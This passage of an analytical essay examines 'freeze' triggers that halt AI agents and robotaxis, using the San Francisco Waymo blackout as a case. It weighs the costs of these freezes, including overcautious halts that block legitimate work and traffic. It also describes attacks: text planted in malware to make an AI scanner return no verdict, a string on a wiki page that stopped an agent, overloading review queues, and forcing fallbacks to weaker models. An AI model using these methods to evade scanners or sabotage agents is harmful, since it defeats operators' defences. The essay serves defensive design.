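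This helps the attacker if the scanner treats a missing verdict as "nothing found" and so lets the malware in. An agent that follows the unanimity rule, with "don't install" as its default, would keep the file out, because a model that gives no answer hasn't approved anything. The attacker would gain at most a delay. But a saboteur could block a legitimate package by putting the same text in it.

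ESET and JFrog recommend further checks whenever a model returns no answer. Conventional malware detection still works on these files, and Cohen points out that text written to manipulate a scanner is itself suspicious.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Bloomberg Law's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, although nobody was attacking them.

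A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally it first asks a remote worker to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of San Francisco's December power outage, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Even if all of these stoppages happened at dark signals, the cars crossed more than four dark signals for each one.

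Waymo hasn't described its cars as following a unanimity rule, but they also stayed where they were when an approval was missing. Staying still is safe in a parking space but puts other people at risk in a traffic lane. According to a summary of a later city hearing from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

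Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated car should reach when it can't finish its trip. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the term needs a lower limit. In his view, a car arguably belongs in a lower class of automation if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, rather than continuing safely or reaching a minimal risk condition.

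The cars' caution was correlated because they shared a design and met the same unusual conditions on the same evening. Christiano had feared a similar correlation among learners that share a model set. A single car waiting for advice at a dark junction does little harm, but many waiting at once can block a city's streets. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so one car's freeze could hold up another that did not need advice.

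### More questions than people to answer them

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose remote workers can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive three. If a blackout raises that to 15, after an hour 300 requests will be waiting, and a new one will wait half an hour. If new requests then halve to 7.5 a minute, staff will still need two hours to clear the backlog.

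A saboteur could stop such a fleet by confusing just enough cars to push the requests above ten a minute. ESET expects attackers to try something similar in offices by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review and exploiting the delay.

Smith suggests that managing the queue poorly could have made the delays worse than the shortage alone would have. If one car is blocking five others, staff should help it first, which they can't do if the system treats every car separately. He also suggests that the outage may have cut the wireless links, or that the cars may have rejected the remote workers' recommendations. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a remote worker doesn't take control of the car, so a human's approval may not be enough to end a freeze.

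Emergency dispatchers trying to get the streets cleared also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times. One spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

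Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the city that it had trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for prioritizing problems. It declined to say how many remote workers it has for each car or when it would have more capacity.

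These changes targeted blackouts, but other conditions have stopped the cars since. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

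### When a trigger is worth leaving open

An operator can compare the harm that a trigger prevents with the work it stops. Leaving the trigger open to outsiders is worthwhile if

r_h · d · (H − F) > r_f · F.

Here r_h is the share of the agent's tasks that would do harm, d is the share of those harmful tasks that the trigger stops, H is the harm one such task would do if it weren't stopped, F is the loss from a freeze, and r_f is the rate of hostile or false freezes per task. A justified freeze prevents H but causes F, so its net benefit is H − F.

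Suppose that one task in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful task would cause a loss of 1,000, and the trigger stops half of them. In 10,000 tasks, the trigger stops five harmful ones. If each freeze causes a loss of 10, this saves 5 × 990 = 4,950, which is enough to offset 495 hostile or false freezes. The trigger is therefore worth leaving open as long as r_f is below about 0.05. If each freeze causes a loss of 200, the saving is 5 × 800 = 4,000, which offsets only 20 such freezes, so r_f has to stay below 0.002.

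A freeze can do more harm during an incident, because the agents share reviewers and roads. With 100 false freezes in 10,000 tasks, the trigger easily passes the test if F, the harm from each freeze, is 10, but fails badly if F is 200. An operator who measured F on a quiet day, when a remote worker answered within seconds, might keep a trigger that does more harm than good in a blackout.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. The Wikipedia editor lost nothing by freezing a stranger's agent, while Jacobs lost twelve hours. In San Francisco, by contrast, other drivers and the emergency services bore much of the burden of Waymo's caution. Smith argues that first responders in such cities are effectively subsidising automated vehicles.

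The rates also change once people know about the trigger. Operators who expect someone to stop their agents will filter out the trigger, as Jacobs did. If filtering cuts d from 0.5 to 0.05, the highest acceptable r_f falls to a tenth of its previous value. The agents that still stop will increasingly be those whose operators had no reason to expect trouble.

Hostile freezes will become more common if attackers gain from them. A prankster gains little from halting one agent, but a malware author gains a great deal if the scanner lets unread files through. Each hostile freeze then does as much harm as the infection it allows, so F equals H and the left side of the test is zero. The trigger therefore isn't worth leaving open, however rare the attacks are. If the scanner quarantines unread files instead, a delay is all the operator suffers and all the attacker gains.

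### What each remedy gives up

One remedy is to let only certain people trigger a freeze, for example by requiring a digital signature on every stop command. A commenter on Aphyr's post predicted a simpler version, in which Anthropic would accept the test string from a developer's own request but ignore it in material the model reads. Either measure would have protected Jacobs' agent from the talk page, but it would also have prevented the editor from stopping the agent, and the person who first notices harm often lacks the credentials to trigger a freeze.

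A narrow official channel can restore some of that access. San Francisco expects Waymo's cars to stay out of geofenced areas at emergency scenes, under rules that include the state law AB 1777. Such a channel still has to work when everyone needs it. The city's dispatchers already had a hotline to Waymo, but it was overwhelmed during the blackout.

Authentication can do little to prevent freezes that come from an agent's own judgement. A safety filter reacts to a file's contents, and a unanimity agent's models react to the evidence they read, whoever supplied it. An operator could make the agent accept only signed evidence, but it would then miss most of what it needs to know.

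Rate limits cap the damage from false alarms. If the operator allows ten freezes a day and loses 10 units of value in each, a saboteur can't cause a loss of more than 100 units a day. But real emergencies also come in bursts. A limit on confirmation requests during the blackout would have forced cars either to cross without an answer or to stay where they were. An attacker could also use up the day's freezes with false alarms and then do harm when no more are allowed. Separate limits for each source reduce this risk, provided the attacker can't easily pose as many sources.

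A partial freeze stops only the work that the trigger concerns. Jacobs' agent could have stopped reading Wikipedia and carried on with its email, and Olejnik recommends isolating tasks so that one refusal can't halt a whole batch. But a hijacked agent can still do harm through whatever remains switched on. Suppose a partial freeze lowers the cost from 200 to 20 but stops only 30% of harmful tasks instead of half. In 10,000 tasks, it prevents three harmful ones and saves 3 × 980 = 2,940, enough to offset 147 hostile or false freezes, compared with 20 for a full freeze. In this example, the partial freeze is better if hostile freezes are common, but the full freeze is better if there are none, because it saves 4,000.

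A freeze can also expire, which limits the damage from an unnoticed attack but lets a harmful agent resume without review. A patient attacker can wait for the freeze to end. Expiry also fails when the cause is still there. Jacobs' scheduled task restarted on every run and stopped again because the string remained on the page and later in the saved context. A useful expiry rule therefore has to discard the saved material that caused the halt, but doing that automatically might destroy evidence of an attack.

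The agent can switch to a fallback instead of stopping completely. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* recommends retrying a refused request on another Claude model, and refusals now include a category and an explanation. Developers still have to check for refusals, because a refusal arrives as a successful response and monitoring based on error rates will miss it. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that requests flagged by its safeguards on frontier AI development would visibly fall back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, an older model.

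A fallback keeps some work going, but an attacker who can trigger it can choose which model handles a request. If the second model is less capable, it inspects the request less well, and if its filters are looser, the first model's caution gives little protection. Human reviewers may judge better, but they are the easiest fallback to overload.

A robotaxi's best fallback is probably to park somewhere harmless, but that takes some driving and a free space, so it's easier to arrange before trouble starts. Days after its cars got stuck in the November floods, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of another storm, as St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. A planned pause costs Waymo its fares and leaves passengers without a ride even if the storm turns out to be mild, but it keeps the cars from standing in the road when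 the rain arrives.
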